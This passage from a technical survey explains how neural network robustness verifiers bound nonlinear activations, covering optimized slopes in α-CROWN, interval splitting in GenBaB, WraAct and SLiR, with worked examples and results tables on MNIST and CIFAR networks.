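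Yet SOL left many images uncertified. Kern and colleagues attacked the GELU network on MNIST and found no adversarial example for 92 of the 100 images, 19 more than SOL certified. An unsuccessful attack doesn't prove that the network is robust on an image, but better bounds might certify some of these 19.

*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* gives an example in which the lines that enclose the smallest area are the wrong choice. Two neurons apply the sigmoid on $[-2, 2]$, and the verifier must prove that the difference between two class scores stays positive. The upper line $0.204x + 0.527$ and the lower line $0.204x + 0.472$ are optimal by the midpoint test, up to rounding. They give the difference a computed range of $[-0.079, 6.073]$, so the proof fails. Tangents at the two endpoints enclose about six times as much area,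 but they give a range of $[0.177, 5.817]$, so the proof succeeds.

The same paper compares two verifiers, VeriNet and DeepCert. Henriksen and Lomuscio implemented their smallest-area lines in VeriNet, whereas DeepCert sometimes uses a tangent parallel to the other bounding line instead. On 20 networks with S-shaped activations, VeriNet's average certified perturbation was larger on 13 and DeepCert's on the other seven. The differences were mostly around 1%.

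## Optimized slopes and split intervals in auto_LiRPA, 2021 to 2025

The synthesis methods up to SOL choose a neuron's lines from its pre-activation interval alone. The developers of auto_LiRPA instead adjusted the lines based on the resulting output bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives every ReLU neuron a family of sound lines and uses gradient descent to choose the combination that gives the best output bound. This method, α-CROWN, appeared at a conference in 2021, and the *Documentation for auto_LiRPA* lists it among the library's algorithms.

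### Slopes chosen by their effect on the output

On an interval that contains zero, $\alpha x$ is a sound lower line for ReLU for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the two-neuron network used earlier to explain back-substitution, leaving $\alpha$ open for the first neuron gives

$$y \;\ge\; \alpha(2x + 1) - 0.25(2x - 1) - 0.75 + 0.5 \;=\; (2\alpha - 0.5)\,x + \alpha .$$

The minimum of this line over $[-1, 1]$ is $\alpha - |2\alpha - 0.5|$, which is largest at $\alpha = 0.25$. Any slope between 1/6 and 1/2 proves the property, so of the two slopes tried earlier, 0.25 succeeds and 1 fails.

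The best slope depends on the rest of the network, which the smallest-area rule does not take into account. For example, if the output were $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ alone, the best slope would be 0.

A real network has thousands of such slopes. Since auto_LiRPA computes bounds with PyTorch operations, the software that differentiates a training loss can also differentiate the output bound with respect to every slope. α-CROWN takes a step in the direction that raises the lower bound, then moves any slope that has left $[0, 1]$ back to the nearest end. No solver has to check the result, because every member of the family is sound. Stopping early or reaching a poor local optimum costs only tightness. (Xu and colleagues print the optimization of the lower bound as a minimum over $\alpha$, which would select the worst slopes. They mean a maximum.)

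If the pre-activation intervals stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program that imposes both $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge 0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge z$. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than that program because the slopes in early layers also affect the intervals of later neurons, and narrower intervals allow tighter lines in the next step. A linear program must keep the intervals fixed because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear.

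Xu and colleagues combined the optimized slopes with ReLU splitting on a GPU and tested them on three CIFAR networks. On the deepest network, their verifier took 82 seconds per property on average and timed out on 1.6% of properties. The best competitor based on linear programming took 1,846 seconds and timed out on 18.4%. Much of that speed comes from the GPU and processing many subproblems at once, but a separate analysis showed that the optimized slopes were also crucial.

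### Every function needs its own family

Xu and colleagues derived a family of sound lines only for ReLU, though they expected the method to extend to other functions. For each other function, someone has to find such a family and describe it with parameters whose limits a program can compute. For S-shaped functions, the parameter is the point where a tangent touches the curve, and its limits depend on the interval. On $[-2, 2]$, for example, an upper tangent to the sigmoid may touch anywhere from about 0.92 to 2.

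Shi and colleagues derived the family for GELU by hand as part of GenBaB, their verifier for general nonlinear functions. An interval on one side of zero contains at most one of the two points where GELU's curvature changes sign, so a rule like the one for S-shaped functions applies. If the interval contains zero in its interior, the upper line is the chord, which has no free parameter.

They give no proof that this chord is sound, but the argument is short. GELU is $x \cdot \Phi(x)$, and $\Phi$ is increasing, so $x\,\Phi(x) \le x\,\Phi(u)$ for $x$ between 0 and $u$. The curve therefore lies on or below the segment from the origin to its right endpoint. Similarly, it lies on or below the segment from its left endpoint to the origin. The chord passes above the origin, so it lies on or above both segments. The same argument covers Swish and Mish, since each is $x$ times an increasing function.

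The lower line is a tangent to the convex middle part. It rises above the curve at the left endpoint if its touching point is too far left, and at the right endpoint if the point is too far right. Two binary searches find these limits. On $[-2, 3]$ the touching point may lie anywhere from about −1.18 to 0.98, which gives slopes from about −0.12 to 1.08. The allowed tangents always include $x/2$, the tangent at zero, because $x\,\Phi(x) - x/2 = x\,(\Phi(x) - \tfrac12)$ is never negative.

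The *auto_LiRPA* changelog dates these GELU bounds to September 2023. Shi and colleagues also note that they had to extend the library's fixed-slope method to GELU for their experiments. The weak GELU baselines in the LinSyn, learned-formula and SOL comparisons therefore come from composing bounds, not from this rule.

Shi and colleagues also derived a family of linear bounds for sine, which required a longer case analysis because the curve repeats. For products, they let the verifier use any weighted average of the two lower planes, and likewise of the two upper planes. This is sound because a weighted average of two lower bounds is also a lower bound, and the same holds for upper bounds.

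This adds some freedom to composed bounds but doesn't make them tight. For Swish on $[-1.5, 5.5]$, no mixture of the two lower planes improves on the better one, which still leaves more than three times the smallest possible area.

### Splitting an interval

In the two-neuron example, the optimized slope gives a lower bound of 0.25, but the true minimum of $y$ is 0.5. Splitting the second neuron's interval at zero raises the bound to 0.5. If $z_2 \le 0$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ is exactly 0, and using the lower line 0 for the first neuron gives $y \ge 0.5$. If $z_2 \ge 0$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ is exactly $z_2$, and using the lower line $z_1$ for the first neuron gives $y \ge 2.5$. Every input falls into at least one of the two cases, so $y \ge 0.5$ for all inputs.

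Branch and bound repeats such splits on the cases that remain unproved. Zero is the only sensible split point for ReLU, because the function is exactly linear on each side. A smooth function is still curved in each half, so the verifier has to choose where to split and may need to split the same neuron again.

Splitting also reduces the loss from composition. The table shows the composed lines, rounded to three decimals, for Swish on $[-1.5, 5.5]$ and on each half of that interval. On the right half, where the sigmoid is concave, its upper line is the tangent at the midpoint.

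| Interval | Lower line | Upper line | Enclosed area |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1.5, 5.5] | −0.149x − 0.497 | 0.822x + 0.959 | 23.8 |
| [−1.5, 2] | −0.149x − 0.497 | 0.575x + 0.612 | 4.5 |
| [2, 5.5] | 0.947x − 0.132 | 1.041x − 0.206 | 1.0 |

One split reduces the total area from 23.8 to 5.5, slightly less than the best single pair of lines encloses on the whole interval. The lower line on the left half is unchanged, but it no longer extends to $x = 5.5$, where it was loosest. The best lines for the two halves would enclose only about 2.3, so composition still loses precision. Each split also turns one subproblem into two, so splitting ten neurons once each can create as many as 1,024 subproblems.

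GenBaB, which Shi and colleagues released as a preprint in 2024 and published in 2025, makes such splits at the inputs of any nonlinear operation, including products. It proceeds as follows:

1. It computes an output bound with optimized slopes and stops if the bound proves the property.
2. Otherwise it takes an unproved subproblem and chooses a neuron, with interval $[l, u]$, and a split point $p$. It makes one copy of the subproblem with the interval $[l, p]$ and another with $[p, u]$.
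3. It recomputes the lines for the operations that use this neuron, and then the output bound for each copy. To save time, it keeps the intervals of all other neurons.
4. It discards every copy whose bound is above zero and returns to step 2 with the rest, until none remain or time runs out.

GenBaB uses a technique from an earlier ReLU verifier, β-CROWN, to restrict back-substitution to the inputs for which $z \le p$, which narrowing the interval doesn't do by itself. Suppose $L(x)$ is a lower bound on the output whenever $z \le p$. For any $\beta \ge 0$, $L(x) + \beta(z - p)$ is also a lower bound for those inputs, because the added term is never positive there. The minimum of this new bound over all inputs can be higher than that of $L$, so the verifier optimizes $\beta$ together with the slopes.

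### Where to split, and which neuron

The midpoint can be a poor place to split. For GELU on $[-1, 5]$, the smallest-area linear bounds enclose an area of 3.25. Splitting at the midpoint, 2, reduces the total area to 1.72, while splitting at 0.1 reduces it to 0.54. GELU bends most near zero and is almost straight on the right, so a split at 2 leaves most of the curvature in the left piece.

GenBaB finds good split points before it verifies any images. For pairs $(l, u)$ on a grid between −5 and 5, it tries candidate points and stores in a table the one that leaves the smallest total area over both parts. For functions of one variable, the grid spacing is 0.01. During verification, it looks up the nearest stored pair, and if that gives no valid point, it tries the midpoint. GenBaB builds the table once per network, which took 49 seconds for the sigmoid and 82 seconds for GELU. Unlike Paulsen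 and Wang's table of learned formulas, this table needs no soundness proof, because splitting anywhere inside the interval is sound.

Choosing which neuron to split is harder, because computing the new output bound for every candidate would take too long. GenBaB estimates the bound instead. When the verifier first computes the pre-activation intervals, it also obtains linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the network's input, and GenBaB stores them. To score a candidate, it recomputes the lines right after that neuron and substitutes the stored bounds, skipping the layers between the neuron and the input. An older ReLU heuristic, BaBSR, stops before the input and drops the remaining linear terms, which makes its estimates less precise.

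The older heuristic with midpoint splits verified 9 of 100 instances on a small sine network. The new heuristic raised this to 56, and adding the stored split points raised it to 60. On a GELU network of the same size, the counts were 64, 74 and 82. The refinements didn't help on a GELU network with 500 neurons per layer, where the older heuristic with midpoint splits verified 39 instances, the new heuristic alone 36, and the new heuristic with stored split points 39.

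### What splitting verified

For their main comparison, Shi and colleagues trained CIFAR classifiers to resist attacks and allowed each pixel to change by up to 1/255. They removed the images that fixed-slope bounds could already certify and those for which an attack found a misclassification, then kept 100 per network. The counts for optimized slopes therefore measure the improvement over fixed slopes. Splitting had a time limit of 300 seconds per instance. In the table, 4×100 means four layers with 100 neurons each.

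| Network | Verified with optimized slopes | Verified with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4×100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4×500 | 16 | 24 |
| Tanh, 4×100 | 25 | 49 |
| Sine, 4×100 | 4 | 60 |
| Sine, 4×500 | 4 | 22 |
| GELU, 4×100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU, 4×200 | 33 | 65 |
| GELU, 4×500 | 27 | 39 |

Splitting roughly doubled the count on the small sigmoid, tanh and GELU networks and made the largest difference for sine. It helped less on wider networks, and wider intervals can also make it ineffective. On the small GELU network, it raised the count from 39 to 65 when pixels could change by up to 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 at 8/255.

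Splitting gave mixed results on architectures with products. It raised the number of verified instances from 3 to 72 out of 92 on a one-layer vision Transformer with six attention heads, but only from 16 to 20 out of 100 on an LSTM with 32 hidden neurons. Outside image classification, GenBaB was tested on a benchmark that checks a network's operating plans for power plants against nonlinear physical constraints. It verified 22 of 23 instances, compared with 16 without splitting, and an attack found a counterexample to the remaining one.

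Shi and colleagues also tested eight sigmoid and tanh networks that other groups had trained on MNIST, using 100 images for each network. Splitting verified more images than optimized slopes alone on six of them. On a convolutional sigmoid network, the number of certified images rose from 65 with fixed slopes to 84 with optimized slopes and 92 with splitting, while attacks showed that at most 97 could be robust. Such limits can also expose mistakes. On another sigmoid network, the published result for a competing verifier was 96 certified images, although attacks showed that at most 92 could be robust.

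None of these experiments used synthesized lines. GenBaB doesn't depend on how a verifier obtains its lines, so it could split intervals and bound each part with LinSyn or SOL, though this would require many more calls to those programs. α-CROWN's scores on the networks from the LinSyn experiments come from later work by Kern and colleagues.

### Parameter search and constraints on several neurons

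A method published in 2024 for sigmoid and tanh networks tunes the parameters of sound lines with a simple search instead of gradient descent. An automated configuration tool adapts the search to each verification problem. On several common benchmarks, the method improved the average lower bound on the output by 25% over the previous state of the art. An image is certified only if its bound rises above zero, so the number of certified images need not rise by the same percentage. The search requires a known way to bound S-shaped curves soundly.

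Other researchers bounded several neurons together. *PRIMA* (2021) explains that bounding each neuron separately, even with the tightest convex region for each, allows far more combinations of outputs than can occur. The two-neuron network has the same problem. Since $z_1$ is always larger than $z_2$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ is never smaller than $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$. This constraint on both neurons proves $y \ge 0.5$ without a split, but separate linear bounds for each neuron cannot express it.

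Finding such constraints means enclosing the convex hull of several neurons' inputs and outputs, which quickly becomes computationally demanding. Ma, Wang and Bai (2025), in *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions*, introduced WraAct, a faster approximate method. It first encloses the activation function with simpler functions made of two straight pieces, then constructs constraints for those. WraAct handled groups of up to eight inputs within 10 seconds. Compared with the leading earlier method, it was 400 times as fast and 150 times as precise on average, and it produced half as many constraints.

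In a verifier, WraAct certified over 40 of 100 benchmark samples, while single-neuron bounds certified fewer than 10. It also certified up to 20 more samples than PRIMA. WraAct's project page lists ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU, sigmoid, tanh and the maximum operation as supported functions, but not GELU or Swish. The developers say the approach can be adapted to other functions, so supporting a new one may still require manual work.

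### Splitting general functions in 2026

Verifiers still usually split piecewise-linear neurons, according to *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), though splitting has also worked for general activation functions. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) extended splitting to neural networks that control physical systems, whose equations of motion are also nonlinear. Their verifier, CLIPPER, can split either the controller's neurons or the region over which it bounds the equations of motion.

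To bound a nonlinear term $f$ in those equations, it starts from two surfaces that enclose $f$ and consist of flat pieces between the points of a grid $P$. If $L$ is the lower surface and $a$ is any slope vector, the offset of the lower plane is

$$b \;=\; \min_{p \in P}\; L(p) - a \cdot p .$$

The surface is flat between neighbouring grid points, so a plane that lies on or below it at every grid point lies on or below it everywhere. CLIPPER can therefore optimize the slopes by gradient methods, as α-CROWN does, but without limiting their values. The bounds are sound for every slope, provided that the two surfaces enclose $f$.

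## Bounds that stay sound for any slope: SLiR, 2026

CLIPPER can try any slope because it recomputes the offset whenever the slope changes. LinSyn and SOL can't do this for activation functions because each run proves that one line is sound, and the proof doesn't carry over to a line with a slightly different slope. α-CROWN, the method of Xu and colleagues, can vary its slopes freely only because experts derived families of sound lines in advance.

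Rerunning LinSyn at every step of slope optimization would be very slow. Paulsen and Wang needed roughly eight seconds per image to compute one set of lines for their MNIST network with Swish. Kern and colleagues take 20 gradient steps for the lower output bounds and 20 for the upper ones, and each step changes the slopes throughout the network. Computing new lines each time would take more than five minutes per image. The optimizer would also need to know how the offset changes with the slope, which dReal doesn't provide.

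Kern and colleagues call their method SLiR, for shifting-based linear relaxations. The optimizer supplies a slope $m$, and SLiR computes the offset $b(m)$, the maximum of $f(x) - mx$ over the interval, so that the line $mx + b(m)$ is a sound upper bound. It has to do this for every neuron at every step, so the maximum must be quick to compute. SLiR uses an exact formula where one exists and a piecewise linear substitute for $f$ otherwise.

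### Exact offsets from critical points

If $f$ is differentiable, $f(x) - mx$ reaches its maximum on $[l, u]$ either at an endpoint or where its derivative, $f'(x) - m$, is zero. If a formula gives all the solutions of $f'(x) = m$ and there are finitely many, SLiR evaluates $f(x) - mx$ at both endpoints and at the solutions inside the interval, then keeps the largest value.

For the sigmoid, write $s = \sigma(x)$. The derivative is $s(1 - s)$, so the condition is a quadratic equation in $s$:

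$$s(1 - s) = m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = \tfrac12 \pm \sqrt{\tfrac14 - m}, \qquad x = \ln\frac{s}{1 - s}.$$

Take the interval $[-1, 3.5]$ and the slope $m = 0.15$. The two solutions are $s \approx 0.816$ and $s \approx 0.184$, which correspond to $x \approx 1.491$ and $x \approx -1.491$. Only the positive one lies in the interval, which leaves three values to compare:

| Point | $\sigma(x) - 0.15x$ |
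|---|---|
| −1 (left endpoint) | 0.4189 |
| 1.491 (critical point) | 0.5926 |
| 3.5 (right endpoint) | 0.4457 |

The offset is therefore 0.5926, and $0.15x + 0.5926$ is the lowest sound upper line with that slope, up to rounding. If the optimizer next tries a slope of 0.16, SLiR repeats the few evaluations for that slope.

If the maximum occurs at a single point $x^*$, that point also gives the derivative of the offset, $b'(m) = -x^*$. Increasing $m$ lowers $f(x^*) - mx^*$ at the rate $x^*$. The location of the maximum also shifts slightly, but this has no first-order effect because $f(x) - mx$ is flat at an interior maximum.

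SLiR can therefore find its starting slopes by gradient descent on the area between the lines. At the interval's midpoint $c$, the upper line's height is $mc + b(m)$, which changes with $m$ at the rate $c - x^*$. In the example this rate is $1.25 - 1.491$, or about −0.24, so a steeper line would enclose less area. The rate reaches zero at $m = 0.1731$, where the line touches the curve at the midpoint, as Biktairov and Deshmukh's test requires. Every local minimum of the height is also a global minimum, because the height is a maximum of functions that are linear in $m$ and is therefore convex in $m$.

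For tanh, the condition is $1 - \tanh^2(x) = m$, so the critical points are

$$x = \pm\,\mathrm{arctanh}\sqrt{1 - m} .$$

Kern and colleagues derive this formula correctly in their appendix, but their main text has arctan instead of arctanh. With $m = 0.5$ on $[-1, 3]$, the correct critical point is $x \approx 0.881$ and the offset is 0.266. A program that used the misprinted formula would put the point at 0.615 and compute an offset of 0.240, and the resulting line would cut through the curve.

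Extra candidates inside the interval are harmless, because $f(x) - mx$ can't exceed its maximum at any point of the interval. A missing candidate can make the line unsound, so SLiR also tests any corners of the function, where the derivative may not exist. This covers every piecewise linear function, including ReLU, leaky ReLU and hard sigmoid.

Kern and colleagues also derive critical points for ELU, the exponential, the square root, arccos, sine, cosine and a hard version of Swish. Sine has infinitely many critical points, but only a few need to be checked. For a slope $m$ between 0 and 1, the peaks of $\sin(x) - mx$ occur at $\arccos(m) + 2\pi k$ for integers $k$, and each is lower than the last by $2\pi m$. The maximum over an interval is therefore at the first peak inside it or at an endpoint.

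SLiR needs little code for each function. For the single-variable functions that both tools support, its bounding rules take up 154 lines, compared with 1,340 for α-CROWN.

For Swish, the equation $f'(x) = m$ is

$$\sigma(x) + x\,\sigma(x)\,(1 - \sigma(x)) = m ,$$

which no simple formula solves. GELU, Mish, LiSHT and AtanSq have the same problem. Log-log is a borderline case: its critical points are $\ln(-W(-m))$, where $W$ is the Lambert function, the inverse of $we^w$. Kern and colleagues handle it with the general method anyway.

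### A piecewise linear envelope built once

The general method replaces $f$ with an upper envelope, a function made of straight pieces that is never below $f$. An offset computed from the envelope is at least as large as $b(m)$, so the line is sound. Proving that the envelope is valid takes the most computation, but the proof doesn't depend on $m$, so SLiR can do it before the first gradient step and then use the same envelope for every slope.

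For each layer, SLiR builds the envelope over a range wide enough to include all the neurons' pre-activation intervals:

1. It approximates the graph with chords laid end to end. Starting from the left, it doubles the length of a trial chord until the error exceeds $10^{-4}$, then uses a root finder to locate the length at which the error equals $10^{-4}$. The next chord starts there.
2. For the chord with slope $\gamma_i$ over $[\xi_i, \xi_{i+1}]$, it computes a number $\hat y_i$ that is at least as large as the maximum of $f(x) - \gamma_i x$ on that stretch. The shifted piece is $\gamma_i x + \hat y_i$.
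3. It builds a lower envelope in the same way, from underestimates of the minimum.

The first step uses ordinary numerical routines from SciPy, which come with no guarantee. A badly placed chord loosens the envelope, but soundness depends only on the shifts in the later steps.

To find the offset for a slope $m$, SLiR maximizes $(\gamma_i - m)x + \hat y_i$ on each piece and takes the largest result. This expression is a straight line, so its maximum is at the right end of the piece if $\gamma_i > m$ and at the left end otherwise. If a neuron's interval ends partway through a piece, SLiR uses only the part inside the interval.

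The table illustrates the calculation for the sigmoid on $[-1, 3.5]$ with three chords. It lists each chord's slope and smallest sound shift, along with the result for $m = 0.15$.

| Stretch | Shifted piece | End with the larger value | Value there after subtracting $0.15x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0.5] | 0.2357x + 0.5046 | 0.5 | 0.5475 |
| [0.5, 2] | 0.1722x + 0.5620 | 2 | 0.6065 |
| [2, 3.5] | 0.0599x + 0.7752 | 2 | 0.5951 |

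The offset is 0.6065, which is sound but 0.0139 higher than the exact value. SLiR shifts each piece separately, so the second and third pieces have different heights at $x = 2$. The envelope can therefore jump between pieces, and SLiR has to treat a shared boundary as two separate ends.

Real envelopes are much finer. A chord of length $w$ deviates from a smooth curve by about $|f''|\,w^2/8$, so to keep the error within $10^{-4}$, chords can be about 0.09 long where the sigmoid bends most and longer elsewhere. Roughly 40 chords cover the whole interval. If the shifts are also accurate to $10^{-4}$, the offset is at most about 0.0002 too high. SOL's results suggest that an excess this small rarely affects which images a verifier can certify.

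The number of proofs no longer depends on the number of neurons. Forty chords need 40 shifts for the upper envelope and 40 for the lower one. The first layer of the MNIST networks has 1,568 neurons, so LinSyn or SOL would have to prove 3,136 lines sound, and another 3,136 after every gradient step. SLiR must still rebuild its envelopes for each image because the ranges change.

### Piyavskii's method on one piece

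Each shift requires an upper bound on the maximum of $g(x) = f(x) - \gamma x$ over a short interval. SLiR computes this bound with a method for functions with a known Lipschitz constant, which Piyavskii published in *A certain algorithm for seeking the absolute extremum of a function* (1972). Shubert described the same method that year, and many authors name it after both.

If $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit, a sample at $y$ limits the function everywhere else: $g(x) \le g(y) + L|x - y|$. Between two neighbouring samples $x_l$ and $x_r$, the limits from the two sides cross at a peak of height

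$$\frac{g(x_l) + g(x_r)}{2} + \frac{L\,(x_r - x_l)}{2} .$$

The function can't rise above the highest peak. Piyavskii's method evaluates $g$ directly below that peak, which replaces the peak with two lower ones. It then repeats this step with the highest remaining peak. That peak is a valid upper limit whenever the method stops, so stopping early affects only how tight the limit is.

For example, the sigmoid's chord over $[1, 2]$ has slope $\gamma = 0.1497$. Since the chord meets the curve at both ends, $g(x) = \sigma(x) - \gamma x$ equals 0.5813 at both. Its true maximum is 0.5930. The sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is 0.25, and the standard rule for a difference of two functions adds their constants, so $L = 0.3997$ for $g$. The resulting upper bound on $g$ first peaks at $x = 1.5$, with a height of 0.7812. Evaluating $g$ there gives 0.5930 and replaces that peak with two of height 0.6871,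 which halves the bound's excess over the true maximum.

*On the Number of Iterations of Piyavskii's Global Optimization Algorithm* proves that this strategy is close to the best possible. If the best algorithm needs $n$ iterations to bring the upper limit within a given distance of the true maximum, Piyavskii's needs at most $2n + 1$.

SLiR's general method requires the user to supply a Lipschitz constant, a limit on the slope of $f$, because it can't be reliably estimated from samples. Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), in *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization*, give the example of a function that is zero except for one tall, narrow spike. Finitely many samples can all miss the spike, so a constant estimated from them can be too low.

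Kern and colleagues make two changes to the method. The first uses the direction of the line $\gamma x$. When $\gamma > 0$, subtracting the line can only slow a rise and speed up a fall, so from left to right $g$ can rise by at most $0.25 - 0.1497 = 0.1003$ per unit, although it can still fall by 0.3997. Adding the constants allows $g$ to change by 0.3997 per unit in both directions. Applying the Lipschitz limit to $f$ and then subtracting the line keeps the smaller limit on rises, which lowers the first peak to 0.6615.

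The other change lets the user supply different slope limits for different parts of the curve. For example, the slope of Swish reaches 1.10 near $x = 2.40$, but to the left of −1.28 it is never steeper than 0.10, so a single global limit would be eleven times too large there. For the sigmoid on $[1, 2]$, a local limit of 0.1966 replaces the global limit of 0.25.

| Method on [1, 2] (true maximum 0.5930) | Highest peak from the two ends | After one refinement |
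|---|---|---|
| Standard Piyavskii | 0.7812 | 0.6871 |
| Lipschitz limit applied to $f$ first | 0.6615 | 0.6469 |
| The same with a local limit | 0.6226 | 0.6183 |

With both changes, the limit from the two endpoints alone is lower than the standard method's limit after one refinement. Refining once improves the new limit less because the added sample falls well to the right of the true maximum.

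When the local limit is smaller than $\gamma$, both limiting lines slope the same way, so the highest value is at an end of the stretch rather than where they cross. SLiR therefore compares the highest peak with the values of $g$ at both ends.

In real runs, SLiR starts with 100 evenly spaced samples on each piece, then refines until the remaining gap is at most $10^{-4}$ or it has done 1,000 refinements. For the sigmoid on a piece of length 0.1, the samples are about 0.001 apart, so even the standard method would start within about 0.0002 of the true maximum.

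Kern and colleagues used functions with known critical points to measure the envelope's drawbacks. They ran both methods on three MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons, using 100 images and a perturbation of 8/255. The table shows the number of certified images after slope optimization and, in brackets, the total time in seconds.

| Activation | Piecewise linear envelope | Exact critical points |
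|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 31 (5,942) | 33 (4,966) |
| Tanh | 21 (11,364) | 21 (4,953) |
| ELU | 64 (7,137) | 64 (4,730) |

With the envelope, SLiR verified two fewer images than with the exact method on the sigmoid network and no fewer on the others. It was slower on all three networks, taking more than twice as long for tanh. The exact method tests a handful of points for any interval, but the envelope needs many pieces when the range of pre-activation values is wide, and SLiR has to check them again for every new slope.

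### Which slopes are worth trying

A sound line can still be looser than necessary. On $[-1, 3.5]$, the sigmoid's upper line with slope 0.3 is $0.3x + 0.5689$, which touches the curve only at the left endpoint. Turning the line clockwise about that point until it touches the curve again gives $0.236x + 0.505$. This line is also sound, and it is lower everywhere except at the left endpoint, so there is no reason to use the steeper one.

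Kern and colleagues prove that if an upper line is steeper than the steepest part of the upper hull, there is always a tighter sound line. The steeper line can touch the hull only at the left endpoint, if at all. Keeping its value there and reducing its slope to the hull's largest slope gives a sound line that is lower everywhere else. The same argument applies from the right endpoint to slopes below the hull's smallest. SLiR therefore keeps the slopes of upper lines between the smallest and largest slopes of the upper hull, and limits the slopes of lower lines in the same way using the lower hull.

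For the sigmoid on $[-1, 3.5]$, this leaves slopes from 0.028 to 0.236 for the upper line. These are the slopes of the tangents at points between about 0.49 and 3.5, the family that experts had derived by hand for S-shaped functions. The lower hull is a single chord, so the lower line has only one useful slope, 0.156. For Swish on $[-1.5, 5.5]$, the upper line has only one useful slope, while the lower line can have any slope from −0.04 to 1.06. SLiR gets all these limits from the shape of the hull, without a separate case analysis for each function.

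SLiR computes the hull from sampled points, or from the chords' endpoints if it has built an envelope. The hull may therefore be slightly wrong, but this can't make a line unsound, since the offset is valid for every slope. The intervals can shrink as the slopes improve, so SLiR recomputes the hull for each neuron at every step.

Kern and colleagues found that optimizing the slopes without these limits was unstable. On a CIFAR network with AtanSq, they minimized the sum of the output's upper bounds, but it rose sharply after the first step at learning rates of 0.05 and 0.1. Limiting the slopes to the hull's range made the increase much smaller, but the result still depended heavily on the learning rate.

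This sensitivity comes partly from the width of the range of useful slopes. For ReLU, the useful slopes of the lower line always run from 0 to 1 when the interval contains zero. In one log-log example from the SLiR paper, they run only from 0.0571 to 0.1248, so a change of 0.05, which is small for ReLU, covers about three quarters of the range. Other neurons in the same network have different ranges.

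SLiR therefore optimizes a free parameter $\theta$ instead of the slope itself and uses the sigmoid to map it into the range:

$$m(\theta) = a_{\min} + (a_{\max} - a_{\min})\,\sigma(\theta) .$$

Every real number $\theta$ gives a slope inside the range, and a given change in $\theta$ moves the slope by an amount proportional to the width of the range. This use of the sigmoid is unrelated to the network's activation function.

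SLiR has to invert the mapping to start from the smallest-area slope. If $p$ is the slope's position in the range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, the correct inverse is $\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1 - p}$, but Kern and colleagues print $\ln p$. With the printed formula, a slope meant to start in the middle of the range would start a third of the way up, though the line would still be sound.

The mapping also means that a slope starting at one end of its range can hardly move, because the sigmoid is almost flat far from zero. SLiR keeps $p$ at least a millionth away from 0 and 1, but $\theta$ can still start near 13.8 or −13.8. Twenty steps at a learning rate of 0.05 are unlikely to bring the slope to the middle of its range. A slope can start at the end for Swish on $[-1.5, 5.5]$, where the smallest-area lower line has a slope of 1.063, the top of the range. Kern and colleagues do not report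 how often this limits the optimization.

### Removing one part at a time

Kern and colleagues measured what each part contributes by running reduced versions of SLiR on the six MNIST networks, again with 100 images each. The table gives the number of images certified after optimization, except in the first row. "Loose slope limits" means a slope could take any value between the smallest and largest derivative of $f$ on the interval.

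| Version | AtanSq | GELU | LiSHT | Log-log | Mish | Swish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SLiR before optimization | 18 | 72 | 81 | 23 | 63 | 76 | 333 |
| Full SLiR | 25 | 75 | 86 | 32 | 66 | 76 | 360 |
| Standard Piyavskii | 25 | 74 | 86 | 31 | 64 | 76 | 356 |
| Lipschitz limit on $f$ first, no local limits | 25 | 74 | 86 | 32 | 65 | 77 | 359 |
| Local limits only | 25 | 74 | 86 | 32 | 64 | 76 | 357 |
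| Loose slope limits | 22 | 74 | 79 | 25 | 64 | 76 | 340 |
| Slope optimized directly | 22 | 74 | 86 | 24 | 64 | 76 | 346 |

The changes to Piyavskii's method added only four certified images out of 360. They narrowed the average range of the class scores, but the standard method started with 100 samples per piece and was already accurate enough for nearly every image. A user who knows only one global Lipschitz constant can therefore certify almost as many images.

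How the slopes are handled matters much more, especially for log-log. In the full version, optimization raised the number of certified log-log images from 23 to 32. Loose slope limits lowered the final number to 25, and optimizing the slope directly lowered it to 24, so either change removed most of the gain. For AtanSq, each change lowered the final number from 25 to 22.

For LiSHT, by contrast, direct optimization did not reduce the number of certified images, while loose limits reduced it from 86 to 79. Before optimization, SLiR certified 74 images with loose limits and 81 in the full version. Optimization added five in both cases, so the loss came from worse starting lines, which SLiR no longer moved into the hull's range.

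The version with loose limits, which does not compute the hulls, took about 30% less time in total over the six networks. Smaller timing differences between versions are hard to interpret, because the full version took 5,763 seconds on the AtanSq network in this experiment but 6,808 seconds in the main comparison with other tools.

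## Synthesized, composed and hand-derived bounds on the same networks

Most earlier papers on automatic bounds compared a new method with composed bounds and at most one other method. Kern and colleagues compared five methods on the same six MNIST and six CIFAR networks. Synthesized bounds certified far more images than composed ones, and about as many as hand-derived ones or slightly more, so the verifier lost almost no tightness on these networks when a program chose its bounds.

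The test used the same images and perturbations as before. Kern and colleagues also attacked every network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in small steps that favour a wrong class. No sound method can certify more images than the number on which this attack failed.

The table gives the number of certified images out of 100. For α-CROWN and SLiR, the number before the arrow is the result with the initial lines, and the number after it is the result after 20 optimization steps per output bound. "Learned formula" is the example-guided method of 2022.

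| Network | Attack ceiling | SOL | LinSyn | Learned formula | α-CROWN | SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AtanSq | 88 | – | – | 16 | 1 → 3 | 18 → 25 |
| MNIST, GELU | 92 | 73 | 72 | 70 | 64 → 70 | 72 → 75 |
| MNIST, LiSHT | 95 | – | – | 11 | 0 → 9 | 81 → 86 |
| MNIST, log-log | 85 | 24 | 23 | – | – | 23 → 32 |
| MNIST, Mish | 92 | – | – | 28 | 0 → 6 | 63 → 66 |
| MNIST, Swish | 86 | 76 | 76 | 74 | 34 → 47 | 76 → 76 |
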